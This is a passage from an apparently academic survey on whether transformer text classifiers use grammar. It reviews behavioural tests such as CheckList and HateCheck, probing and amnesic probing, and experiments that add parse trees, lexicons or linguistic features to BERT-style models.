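| Minimum functionality | "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% | 55.4% | 54.8% |
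| Invariance | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Directional expectation | "You are lame." added | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

BERT was right on 91.5% of the SST-2 validation sentences that contain a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of the CheckList sentences ending in "but it wasn't". Barnes and colleagues found that ignoring a negation often does no harm, but the correct labels of these CheckList sentences depend entirely on the negation.

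Some failures are weak evidence about grammar. BERT failed 98.4% of sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", which should be neutral. But SST-2 has only positive and negative labels, and the researchers counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. BERT also failed 94.6% of neutral sentences without a negation.

Writing tests this way also helped people find errors. Eighteen practitioners had two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those given the list of abilities and the templates found an average of 6.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, while those given neither found 2.2. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) later adapted CheckList's edits to language models that classify from examples in a prompt.

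### Negated and quoted hate speech

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to hate speech in *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate and reviewed earlier error analyses, then wrote 29 tests with 3,728 cases in total. Eighteen tests contain different expressions of hate. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, to catch classifiers that react to keywords.

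They tested two BERT classifiers, trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial tools, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives failure rates on five of the tests. The researchers filled in each template once for each of seven groups, and the examples here use one of those groups.

| Test | Example | Correct label | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
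|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred | "I hate immigrants." | hateful | 11.4% | 9.3% | 1.4% | 92.1% |
| Hate that uses negation | "Immigrant lives do not matter." | hateful | 15.0% | 39.3% | 3.6% | 97.1% |
| Negated hate | "No immigrant deserves to die." | not hateful | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." | not hateful | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
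| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two immigrants." | not hateful | 79.4% | 41.3% | 15.9% | 0.0% |

Perspective did well on hateful sentences that use negation but terribly on sentences that negate hate. It could have flagged both kinds because of their other words, so its success on the first kind doesn't show that it handled "not" correctly.

Some later language models handle negation better, but not quotation. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three open models on HateCheck, with several definitions of hate speech in the prompt, and averaged the results. On negated hate, Llama-3 failed 37% of cases, Flan-T5 22% and Mistral below 24%. On hate quoted to condemn it, the failure rates were 94% for Llama-3, 85% for Flan-T5 and 77% for Mistral, all higher than BERT's. To classify quoted hate correctly, a model has to recognise that the writer rejects the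 quoted words, which takes more than attaching "no" to the right verb. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extended this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, including Tagalog and Thai, and to newer models such as Gemini and o3.

### What passing and failing mean

If a classifier fails a test by flagging "No immigrant deserves to die", nobody should rely on it for negated statements, however high its average accuracy. But the cause can't be identified from the failure alone. Röttger and colleagues point out that the training data may lack such sentences or that the network may be unable to represent the distinction. Their two BERT classifiers scored 79.4% and 41.3% on neutral mentions, and this difference must come largely from the data, because the network is the same.

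A passed test supports a much weaker conclusion. SiftNinja passed 96.2% of the negated-hate cases, but it labelled almost everything harmless and missed 91% of the hateful cases overall. We need to look at a test together with its opposite before concluding that the classifier has any grasp of negation.

Templates also make the evidence look larger than it is. The 133 cases of negated hate correspond to about 19 sentence patterns, each repeated for seven groups. If the patterns were a random sample of negated hate and a classifier passed every case, we could say with 95% confidence only that it fails on less than about 15% of such sentences, because $0.05^{1/19}\approx 0.85$. With 133 independent sentences, the limit would be about 2%. But the researchers wrote the patterns themselves, so even the 15% limit may not hold for the ways people negate things online.

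Röttger and colleagues call this limitation "negative predictive power", meaning that good performance shows the absence of one particular weakness rather than a general strength. For example, the BERT trained on pairs like those in HANS scored about 100% on HANS but only 33% on the long misleading comparisons.

### Reading grammar from the vectors

Behavioural tests can't tell whether a classifier that fails lacks the grammatical information or has it and ignores it. To find out, researchers use probes. They run a trained model over sentences in which people have marked, for instance, every word's part of speech, and save the vector of each word. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the mark from the vector, while the model itself stays unchanged. In the simplest case the probe is a logistic regression. The probability that it gives to the tag $t$ for a word with vector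 $z$ is

$$P_\theta(t\mid z)=\frac{\exp(\theta_t\cdot z)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\theta_{t'}\cdot z)}$$

where $\theta_t$ is a learned list of weights for that tag. If the probe correctly tags "casting" as a noun in sentences outside its training data, the vector presumably contains that information.

The probe might have done the learning itself, however. A vector usually reveals which word it belongs to, and a probe that memorises "casting is a noun" will often be right without any grammatical information from the model. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. They give every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag, so that "casting" might always be type 7 and "movie" always type 3, and train the same kind of probe to predict these tags. They contain no grammar, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two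 accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real tags}-\text{accuracy on arbitrary tags}$$

*Post-hoc analysis of Arabic transformer models* (Abdelali, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) used this check on nine models. The table shows the results for one of them, CAMeLBERT. In the first two rows, the probe received the vectors from all layers. In the last two, it received only a small set of vector entries that were nearly enough to predict the real tags. The accuracy on arbitrary tags can be calculated from the other two figures.

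| Text and input to the probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic, all entries | 95.8% | 56.6% | 39.2 |
| Gulf Arabic, all entries | 93.0% | 87.4% | 5.6 |
| Standard Arabic, selected entries | 94.9% | 43.8% | 51.1 |
| Gulf Arabic, selected entries | 92.6% | 70.0% | 22.6 |

The probe's accuracy on the real tags alone suggests that the model encodes parts of speech almost as well for Gulf Arabic as for Standard Arabic. But when the probe used all entries, it learned arbitrary tags for Gulf Arabic nearly as easily as the real ones. Abdelali and colleagues write that high selectivity rules out memorisation. This is convincing for Standard Arabic, but for Gulf Arabic selectivity was below 10 points in all nine models. Restricting the input left the probe less room to memorise and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags, so the restricted probe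 gives better evidence.

### Removing grammar from the vectors

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present. A small calculation on BERT's final layer shows why the classifier may not use it. Let $w$ be the output layer's weights for "negative" minus its weights for "positive", so that $w\cdot C$ is the difference between the two labels' scores. Let $u$ be a direction, of length one, along which a probe can read from the CLS vector $C$ whether "horrible" describes the film or the casting. Removing that direction gives

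$$C'=C-(u\cdot C)\,u$$

and lowers the score difference by $(u\cdot C)(w\cdot u)$. Suppose the difference is 3, which means a 0.95 probability of "negative", and $u\cdot C=2$. If $w\cdot u=0.5$, the difference falls to 2 and the probability to 0.88. If $w\cdot u=0$, nothing changes, although the probe reads the information equally well in both cases. The probe's accuracy depends on $C$ and $u$, and the classifier's use of the information depends also on $w$, which the probe never touches.

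In a real transformer, the information may lie in several directions and in earlier layers, where its effect on the label passes through further computation. Yanai Elazar and colleagues published a method for this situation in 2021 under the name *amnesic probing*:

1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the commonest tag.
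4. Let the model continue from the altered vectors and measure how much worse it performs its own task.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from fresh vectors, to see how much damage any removal of that size would do.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's prediction of hidden words. They found that a probe's accuracy in recovering a property did not reliably indicate how much BERT depended on that property. This result removes the justification for treating a successful probe as evidence of use, as earlier studies often did.

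The method also has weaknesses. It removes only what a linear probe can find, so a model might still use the same information in another form. Removing part-of-speech information also removes whatever tends to go with it, including some information about which word it is, and this may cause the drop in performance. The altered vectors can also be unlike any the model has processed, which raises the same doubt as deleting words from a text. The comparison with random directions reduces this last problem but doesn't eliminate it.

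### What 337 studies found

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles from before August 2025, with 3,074 results on the syntactic knowledge of transformer language models. Most of the articles study language models in general, not models fine-tuned to classify texts, so they show what syntactic knowledge a classifier could use.

Many behavioural results come from BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical respect. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, for example "Many girls insulted themselves" over "Many girls insulted herself". Models scored 72% on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on matters of form, with a median above 85% for every kind of agreement, such as that between subject and verb. The median was below 75% for several phenomena in which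 grammar and meaning interact, including quantifiers, what a pronoun can refer to, and where words such as "ever" may occur.

Graichen and colleagues then analysed over 1,500 accuracy scores, covering 113 languages, from studies without a standard benchmark. Agreement and parts of speech were again easier than average (by 11 and 12 percentage points respectively), and negation was harder (by 9). The division was less clear here, because hierarchical structure, a formal matter, was also harder than average and pronoun reference was not. A single study supplied 77% of the agreement scores. Accuracy also rose by about 6.5 points with each step up a scale of digital support for languages.

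Evidence from inside the models looks more consistently positive than evidence from their behaviour. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information, though journals and conferences may favour such results. Probes succeeded at similar rates across phenomena, even though the models' behaviour varied widely. If a probe's success measured how well a model can apply its knowledge, negation should have been harder for probes too, as it was for the models. Graichen and colleagues treat this mismatch as further evidence that probes do not reliably measure whether a model uses its knowledge.

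Few studies directly test whether a model uses its knowledge of grammar. Only 19% used interventions, meaning that they altered something inside the model and observed the effect. The 19% appears to be a share of all the reviewed studies, not just of the 140 that examined internal mechanisms, which would make it about 64 articles. One study located the parts of the language model Gemma 2B that make verbs agree with their subjects. When the researchers shifted the activity of those parts on Spanish sentences towards their activity on English ones, the model switched between singular and plural verbs. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can give, but it concerns only one rule in one model.

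The evidence is also narrow. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results, and 69% of the articles cover only English. All the BLiMP scores for models with more than a billion parameters came from decoders, so it is not yet clear from this literature whether a large encoder would do better.

### When is a grammatical explanation justified?

Suppose someone explains the negative label of "the casting was not bad but the movie was horrible" by saying that the classifier connected "horrible" with "movie". A parse tree shows that the connection exists in the sentence. Showing that it affected the label requires tests on the fine-tuned classifier, which may not use all the information in the pre-trained BERT.

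A first test is to swap the two descriptions. If the label changes to positive, the classifier is at least sensitive to word order. But it might only be following the last expression of sentiment, which would give the correct label both times. "The movie was horrible, although the casting was not bad" tests for this, because the last expression is favourable but the review is still negative. A convincing result needs many such sentences with varied wording.

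If the classifier passes, one can probe its vectors for which adjective describes which noun, check the probe with a control task, and then remove that information from the vectors. If the classifier can then no longer tell the exchanged versions apart but still labels simple sentences such as "the movie was horrible" correctly, that is good evidence for the grammatical explanation. If the removal has no effect, the classifier probably reached the right labels some other way, or the information survived in a form that the linear probe missed.

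The last steps require access to the vectors. If a language model is available only through a company's interface, researchers can run only the behavioural tests. These can support the claim that the model's labels agree with a grammatical rule on the sentences tested, but they can't establish that the model applies the rule.

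## Does adding linguistic knowledge make the classifier more accurate or robust?

If a classifier doesn't learn from its training data who did what to whom, its developers can try supplying grammatical information. They can also add word lists or measurements such as sentence length. Experiments since 2020 suggest that these additions rarely improve the accuracy of a transformer with extensive pre-training by more than a percentage point or so. Networks without pre-training gain more, and classifiers trained on small datasets sometimes do too. Few experiments tested classifiers on unfamiliar or altered text, and most of those that did found little benefit.

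### Five ways to add it

- *Parser training.* Before fine-tuning the transformer as a classifier, developers train it to produce parse trees.
- *Restricted attention.* A parser analyses each text, and the tree determines which words can attend to each other.
- *A graph network.* A second network passes information along the branches of the tree, and developers combine its output with the transformer's.
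- *Lexicon information.* Scores from a word list enter the model as extra vectors or tokens, or as something to predict during pre-training.
- *Feature joining.* Developers append hand-made features to the CLS vector.

After parser training, the classifier needs only the text as input. The other methods usually need a parser, a word list or a feature program for every new text, and errors in these tools can affect the classifier.

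Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, put a graph network on top of BERT. It works like ordinary attention, except that each word attends only to the words linked to it in the parse tree. If $v_i$ is BERT's output vector for word $i$ and $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of words linked to it, the attention weights are

$$s_{ij}=(v_iW_Q)(v_jW_K)^{\top}\qquad\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k\in\mathcal{N}_i}\exp(s_{ik})}$$

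In "the casting was not bad but the movie was horrible", a standard dependency tree links "horrible" to "movie", "was", "but" and "bad". If their scores $s$ are 2, 0, 1 and 1, their weights are 0.53, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.20. "Not" has no link to "horrible", so it gets no weight, but its information can reach "horrible" through "bad" in the next layer. Sachan and colleagues used four such layers.

A gate then mixes the graph network's output $z_i$ with BERT's own vector:

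$$h_i=g_i\odot v_i+(1-g_i)\odot z_i$$

Each entry of $g_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the network learns to set it. If BERT's value for one coordinate is 2.0, the graph network's is −1.0 and the gate is 0.9, the result is 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7. If training pushes every gate towards 1, the tree stops affecting the label.

Feature joining needs less machinery. Suppose a classifier labels texts easy or difficult to read, and the added feature is average sentence length. The example has ten words. If training texts average 18 words per sentence with a standard deviation of 4, the standardised feature is $f=(10-18)/4=-2$. The score for "difficult" minus the score for "easy" is

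$$w_C\cdot C+w_f f+b$$

where $C$ is the CLS vector. If $w_C\cdot C+b=0.5$, the classifier without the feature gives "difficult" a probability of 0.62. With $w_f=0.3$, the feature subtracts 0.6, the probability falls to 0.48 and the label changes to "easy". *BERT Embeddings for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2021) describes a variant for languages with little training data, which passes the joined numbers to a traditional classifier instead of fine-tuning BERT.

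### Training the transformer to parse first

In *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, Glavaš and Vulić (2021) trained BERT and RoBERTa to parse before fine-tuning them for classification. They added a layer that scores every word in a sentence as the possible head of every other word (the word it depends on) and picks the highest score. They then trained the whole model on English sentences with human-made parse trees. Both models learned to parse well, with BERT finding the right head for 91.9% of words and RoBERTa for 93.0%. Finally, they replaced the parsing layer with a classification layer and fine-tuned the models as usual.

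They also tried a version with adapters, which are small layers inserted into the transformer. Parser training changed only the adapters, so it could not overwrite what the model had learned in pre-training. The table gives accuracy on HANS (where word overlap is misleading), MNLI, multiple-choice questions about social situations, and deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases.

| Model | Parser training | HANS | MNLI | Social situations | Paraphrases |
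|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 53.3 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 92.4 |
| BERT | whole model | 56.7 | 84.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |
| BERT | adapters only | 53.3 | 84.1 | 58.3 | 92.4 |
| RoBERTa | none | 67.4 | 88.4 | 67.2 | 94.7 |
| RoBERTa | whole model | 64.5 | 87.7 | 66.5 | 94.9 |
| RoBERTa | adapters only | 66.3 | 87.9 | 67.3 | 94.7 |

The largest gain, 3.4 points, was for BERT on HANS, the test that depends most on grammar. But RoBERTa lost 2.9 points on the same test, and BERT's score of 56.7% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing. HANS scores can also differ greatly between training runs, as they did for Ravuru and Srivastava's repaired BERT. Parser training taught BERT only grammar. It gained far more from the extra training pairs that McCoy and colleagues modelled on HANS, which taught it how grammar bears on inference.

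Glavaš and Vulić found larger gains when a model was tested in a language for which it had no labelled examples. They trained a multilingual BERT to parse the target language, fine-tuned it on English examples of the task and tested it in the target language. To find out whether the trees were responsible, they took four settings where parser training had helped and replaced it with ordinary language-model training on the same sentences.

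| Task and language | No extra training | Parser training | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, French | 86.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |
| Paraphrases, Chinese | 76.4 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Cause and effect, Turkish | 52.0 | 57.4 | 56.4 |
| Cause and effect, Chinese | 61.2 | 65.4 | 63.2 |

Most of the improvement therefore came from training on more text in the target language. The trees may have helped on the Chinese cause-and-effect questions, where the control achieved only about half the gain. Parser training didn't consistently help XLM-R, a multilingual model trained on much more text in each language, and it lowered that model's accuracy on the Turkish questions from 61.2% to 59.2%.

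Glavaš and Vulić compared the models' internal vectors before and after each kind of training to see what the models had learned. Parser training changed BERT's upper layers about as much as training on MNLI did, but in a different way. The authors suggest that these tasks may not require the kind of structure found in parse trees.

### Supplying a tree with every text

Other methods use the parse tree whenever the classifier runs, so the syntactic information cannot be lost after parser training. *Syntax-BERT* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) restricts attention with masks, which are grids of ones and zeros that show which pairs of words are connected. One mask connects each word with its parent in the tree, another with words two steps above it, and others with its descendants or with words on neighbouring branches. Using distances of up to 15 steps and two kinds of parse tree gives 90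 masks per sentence. The model computes attention once per mask with the same pre-trained weights, and a further attention layer learns how much each result should count for the task.

The table shows accuracy on SST-2 and the average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks that includes SST-2 and MNLI.

| Model | SST-2, without trees | SST-2, with trees | GLUE, without trees | GLUE, with trees |
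|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pre-training | 83.9 | 86.4 | 66.1 | 68.8 |
| BERT-Base | 93.5 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| BERT-Large | 94.9 | 96.1 | 80.5 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 95.4 | 96.1 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 96.3 | 96.9 | 83.9 | 84.7 |
| T5-Large | 96.1 | 97.2 | 86.3 | 86.8 |

Bai and colleagues tested whether the trees mattered by giving BERT-Large random masks instead, which kept the model the same size. Its SST-2 accuracy was then 95.0%, almost the same as without any masks. This is good evidence that the added components alone don't explain the gain. However, the effect is small, since the model classified only about 20 more of the 1,822 test sentences correctly with real masks than with random ones. The gain also depended on the layer that weighs the masks, because real trees without that layer gave only 95.1%.

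Sachan and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion by varying the source of the trees. Their main task was semantic role labelling, or marking who did what to whom in a sentence. This task depends heavily on grammar, so parse trees should help, although it isn't text classification. They tested the graph network on top of BERT and also tried feeding the network's output into BERT's attention layers. The table gives F1 scores on newspaper text.

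| Source of the trees | Words with the right head | Graph network on top | Graph network inside attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose parser | 84.2% | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| Parser trained on similar text | 92.7% | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| Human annotators | treated as correct | 90.1 | 91.0 |

BERT without trees scored 87.5. Human-made trees added up to 3.5 points, and automatic ones added nothing, even when the parser was right about nearly 93% of words. A classifier in everyday use has to rely on automatic trees, because people don't annotate incoming reviews by hand. Identifying the relation between two names in a sentence is a task closer to classification. There, automatic trees raised F1 from 77.1 to 77.4 when the graph network was on top of BERT and lowered it to 72.5 when it was inside attention. Even human-made trees didn't help with recognising names.

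Sachan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on trees with parsing errors learns to ignore the trees. Models trained on human-made trees were more sensitive to such errors when later given automatic trees. The human-made trees may also have had an unfair advantage, since annotators marked the semantic roles on these same trees.

Bai and colleagues did report gains with automatic trees on most GLUE tasks, so the two studies don't fully agree. Sachan and colleagues chose training settings that suited plain BERT and reused them for the versions with trees, which may have put those versions at a disadvantage. Bai and colleagues tuned Syntax-BERT's settings for each dataset.

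### Word lists for small training sets

A sentiment lexicon should be most useful when labelled examples are scarce. The word "dreadful" may not appear in any of the 250 reviews used to train a classifier, but a lexicon can mark it as negative. *Neuro-symbolic Models for Sentiment Analysis* (Kocoń, Baran and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Polish consumer reviews with HerBERT, a Polish version of BERT. The added knowledge came from a Polish wordnet, a network of word meanings in which annotators had marked many words for sentiment and emotion.

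Most of their methods did not help. Inserting emotion tokens into the text, as in "happy [JOY] end", made results worse with 250 or 500 training examples and no better with more. They attribute this to the tokens disrupting the natural structure of the text. Joining lexicon features to the text vector, a method called HurtBERT, brought no significant gain either. The exception was Tailored KEPLER, which learns the relations between word meanings in the wordnet at the same time as the sentiment labels. It brought statistically significant gains on small and medium-sized training sets, mainly on reviews that were hard for HerBERT to learn.

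That success did not carry over to a wider test. In *Linguistic Knowledge Application to Neuro-Symbolic Transformers in Sentiment Analysis*, Baran and Kocoń (2022) tested HurtBERT and a version of Tailored KEPLER that used fewer kinds of relation. Neither beat the ordinary transformer on English and Polish datasets, which included the same Polish reviews. They suspect that numbers from a lexicon are distributed differently from the transformer's vectors, which may lead the network to ignore the lexicon's numbers.

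SentiLARE, which adds lexicon information during pre-training, did better. It learns to predict hidden words together with their parts of speech and sentiment. Baran and Kocoń found that it improved F1 by about three points over RoBERTa on some datasets, mostly with small to medium-sized training sets, but not on a dataset of 27 emotions. This is the best result for word lists in either study, but it's unclear how much of the gain came from the word list, because SentiLARE's additional pre-training also used the sentiment labels of whole sentences. A fair control would give RoBERTa the same texts and labels without the lexicon, much as Glavaš and Vulić did for parse trees.

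Simpler networks benefited more reliably. Kocoń and colleagues added wordnet information to a BiLSTM with fixed word vectors and improved its results at five of six training-set sizes. The BiLSTM reached an F1 score of 83%, about four points below a transformer, but processed the test set almost four times as fast.

### Hand-made features for small training sets

Studies of reading difficulty also suggest that the benefit of linguistic features depends on the amount of training data. In 2020, Tovly Deutsch, Masoud Jasbi and Stuart Shieber added such features to neural classifiers on two large collections of texts graded by difficulty. Given enough training data, the features did not improve the best results. Lee, Jang and Lee (2021), in *Pushing on Text Readability Assessment*, extracted 255 features and combined RoBERTa with a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. The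 features helped on smaller datasets, and one combination reached 99% accuracy, 20.3% above the previous best result. That gain is over an earlier system, so it doesn't measure what the features added to RoBERTa. The two findings are compatible if features mostly make up for a shortage of training examples.

Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) had even fewer texts in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*. They predicted how people rate machine-written summaries and translations on a scale from 0 to 6, which is regression, but the design is the same as for a feature-joining classifier. They started with 121 features, such as sentence length and the variety of nouns, used a selection procedure to pick 20, and appended those to a vector of 1,024 numbers from a German transformer. In one version they fine-tuned everything together, and in the other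 they fine-tuned the transformer first and then trained a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of model, on the joined numbers.

The table shows the root mean squared error, for which lower is better. The "four qualities" are aspects such as clarity or grammaticality.

| What the model predicts | Texts | Transformer alone | Joined, fine-tuned together | Joined, with an SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
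| Four qualities of older summaries | 91 | 0.844 | 0.856 | 0.825 |
| Four qualities of older translations | 106 | 0.966 | 0.913 | 0.958 |
| Overall quality of language-model summaries | 77 | 0.950 | 0.971 | 0.891 |
| Overall quality of language-model translations | 77 | 1.007 | 1.173 | 1.087 |
| Four qualities of all these summaries | 168 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.850 |
| Four qualities of all these translations | 183 | 1.484 | 1.449 | 1.465 |

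Pham and colleagues conclude that hybrid models do better in almost all settings. At least one of the two hybrids beat the transformer in five of the six rows, but counting this way gives the hybrids two chances to win and the transformer only one. Counted separately, the hybrids won seven of twelve comparisons. Two of those seven wins are in the last row, where no model explained any of the variation in the ratings.

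The SVM's results on summaries are the most consistent, with an improvement in all three rows. But the SVM had a fifth more texts to learn from, because it could also use the data held out to determine when to stop training the transformer. Pham and colleagues also didn't report results for an SVM trained on the transformer's vector alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the features and how much from the SVM and the extra texts.

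### Unfamiliar and altered text

Grammar is much the same in a newspaper and a novel, so a classifier that relies on it should lose less accuracy when the type of text changes. Sachan and colleagues tested this by training models on the *Wall Street Journal*, with and without human-made syntax trees, and testing them on a collection of 15 other genres. BERT's F1 score fell from 87.5 to 81.5 without trees and from 90.1 to 83.9 with them, a relative loss of 6.9% in both cases. RoBERTa-Large lost 6.1% without trees and 6.6% with them. The trees improved results on both kinds of text but didn't reduce the loss from one to the other.

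Learning to parse had helped older networks. Sachan and colleagues cite results in which a network without this kind of pre-training lost 13.5%, while a similar one that learned to parse during training lost 11.0%. Pre-training alone reduced this drop more than parsing had.

Syntax-BERT tests unfamiliar genres only on the part of MNLI whose genres don't occur in the training data. Adding syntax trees changed accuracy there by −0.5 to +0.9 points, depending on the model. With RoBERTa-Base, the trees raised accuracy on familiar genres from 86.3% to 87.8% but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 86.2% to 85.7%.

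Detecting AI-written text was a harder test of hand-made features. *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) replicated a system from a 2023 contest. The system was trained on legal texts, tweets and encyclopedia articles, and had to recognise machine-written news and reviews. One version scored an F1 of 0.952 on new English texts from the training genres, but only 0.708 on news and reviews.

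The system combines a fine-tuned encoder with predictability scores, which measure the probability that other language models assign to each word. On the unfamiliar English genres, the encoder alone scored 0.564 and the predictability scores alone 0.887. Together they scored 0.810, so adding the encoder made the detector worse. Adding word frequencies and grammar checks lowered the score to 0.796, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

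Skurla and colleagues then added 26 features of style, such as vocabulary variety, sentence structure and punctuation. With these, a random forest that used only linguistic features improved from 0.409 to 0.427 in English and from 0.502 to 0.527 in Spanish. When the forest also received the predictability model's output, the style features added only 0.002 and 0.009. All four gains were within the variation between runs. Shuffling the predictability outputs among the texts lowered F1 by an average of 0.299, compared with 0.035 for vocabulary variety, the most useful group of style features. The signal that held up best on new genres was therefore a statistic from language models, not a hand-written description of language. The machine-written texts came from older models, so the scores don't show how well the system would detect text from current ones.

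Some evidence favours word lists. According to Baran and Kocoń, HurtBERT outperformed BERT in most experiments with abusive language, including those that trained on one dataset and tested on another. The sentiment studies trained and tested on texts from the same datasets. Pham and colleagues did collect separate texts for a final test, but they reported only their best models' results on them, so the test doesn't show whether the features helped. Apart from the HANS results, none of these studies of trees, word lists and German texts measured performance on inputs designed to mislead a classifier, and none tested misspellings. Showing that linguistic knowledge protects a transformer against either would require new experiments.

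### Why the gains shrink as pre-training grows

The formula for feature joining shows how an added feature can be redundant. Suppose one can already calculate the feature from the CLS vector as $f=a\cdot C$, where $a$ is a fixed list of weights. Then

$$w_C\cdot C+w_f f+b=(w_C+w_f a)\cdot C+b$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary classifier without the feature, so the plain transformer can do anything the hybrid can, with different weights. Probes can usually recover syntactic information from a transformer's vectors, so much of what a parser supplies may be redundant in this way.

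Even a redundant feature can help when there are few training examples. To use sentence length, the hybrid has to learn only one weight, while the plain classifier has to find the right combination of 768 numbers, which is difficult with 250 texts and much easier with 25,000. Explicit knowledge adds less as pre-training increases, because the vectors capture more properties of a text and the classifier needs fewer labelled examples to use them.

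The Syntax-BERT results broadly fit this account. The gain on GLUE was 2.7 points for the transformer without pre-training, between 0.8 and 1.3 for BERT and RoBERTa, and 0.5 for T5-Large. Stronger models have less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference, because the trees also closed a larger share of the distance to a perfect score for the transformer without pre-training (8%) than for T5-Large (less than 4%). Glavaš and Vulić likewise found that parser training changed RoBERTa's vectors much less than BERT's, presumably because RoBERTa had already learned more from its larger training text.

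However, human-made trees still improved the pre-trained RoBERTa-Large by two points in semantic role labelling, so an accurate tree can contain information that the model lacks or doesn't use. Better parsers might make some of that gain available in practice. The largest transformer in these tree experiments was T5-Large, which is far smaller than current language models, so the results don't show whether trees would help those models.

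Redundancy also doesn't explain why BERT fails on HANS. Fine-tuning on MNLI rewards a classifier for relying on word overlap. Adding a parse tree to the input doesn't change that reward, but adding or rebalancing training examples does. For a known shortcut, linguistic knowledge may be more useful for choosing training examples than as an extra input.

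## Does building grammar into the model make its decisions visible?

A parse tree that adds almost nothing to accuracy could still be useful because people can read it, unlike a vector of 768 numbers. If the tree helps to choose the label, a developer can highlight the phrases that mattered and show them to the user. But in most hybrid models the transformer's vector also helps to choose the label, and the highlighted tree doesn't show the vector's influence.

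### Turning a parse tree into a vector

*KERMIT* (Zanzotto, Santilli and colleagues, 2020) is a classifier with a grammatical part that people can inspect. It cuts each parse tree into overlapping fragments. The tree for "the movie" has a noun phrase (NP) at the top, an article and a noun below it, and the two words at the bottom. Five fragments start at the NP: the label alone, the label with its two branches, and three larger fragments that add "the", "movie" or both to those branches.

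Every grammatical label and every word has its own vector of 4,000 random numbers, which stays the same throughout training. KERMIT combines these into a vector $v_t$ for each fragment $t$, using an operation that depends on order, so "the movie" and "movie the" get different vectors. The vector for the whole tree is a weighted sum:

$$y=\sum_t \sqrt{\lambda^{k_t}}\;v_t$$

Here $k_t$ is the number of nodes in the fragment, and $\lambda=0.4$ reduces the weight of large fragments. The bare NP has a weight of 0.63, and the five-node fragment that includes both words has 0.10.

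Random vectors with this many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The dot product of a fragment's vector with itself is about 1, but its dot product with another fragment's vector is typically about 0.016 in absolute value. One can therefore check whether $y$ contains a fragment $t$ by taking the dot product of $y$ and $v_t$. BERT's CLS vector doesn't allow this check. The check works best for small fragments. A fragment with eight nodes has a weight of only 0.026, so chance overlaps with the many other fragments of a long sentence could easily hide it.

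KERMIT appends $y$, or the output of a small network that processes it, to the CLS vector of BERT or XLNet (another pre-trained transformer). A softmax layer then predicts the label from the combined vector. To explain a decision, Zanzotto and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the label's score among the numbers in the previous layer according to their contributions and repeats this layer by layer back to $y$. Dot products with the fragment vectors then give each fragment a relevance. A node's relevance is the sum of the relevances of all fragments that contain it, and the program draws nodes with higher relevance larger and redder. A five-node fragment adds its full relevance to each of its five nodes, so the node values don't add up to the label's score.

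### Where the trees helped

Zanzotto and colleagues first kept the transformers' weights fixed and used 11% of the usual training data. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. DBpedia contains encyclopedia entries sorted into 14 classes, and Yelp contains customer reviews.

| Model | AG News | DBpedia | Yelp, five ratings | Yelp, positive or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.9 | 97.1 | 42.9 | 79.2 |
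| BERT, words shuffled | 80.4 | 91.6 | 38.2 | 71.0 |
| Tree vector alone | 25.2 | 69.1 | 49.6 | 85.9 |
| BERT and tree vector | 77.0 | 97.7 | 52.0 | 87.6 |
| XLNet | 79.1 | 92.5 | 46.3 | 82.0 |
| XLNet and tree vector | 77.9 | 94.5 | 53.7 | 89.0 |

The trees helped most with reviews and made news classification worse. Shuffling the words barely affected BERT on news, so Zanzotto and colleagues conclude that topic depends on vocabulary rather than syntax. This conclusion doesn't fully explain why the tree vector alone scored 25.2% on news, which is chance level for four topics. The trees contain the words as well as the grammar, so the tree vector should have picked up some of the vocabulary.

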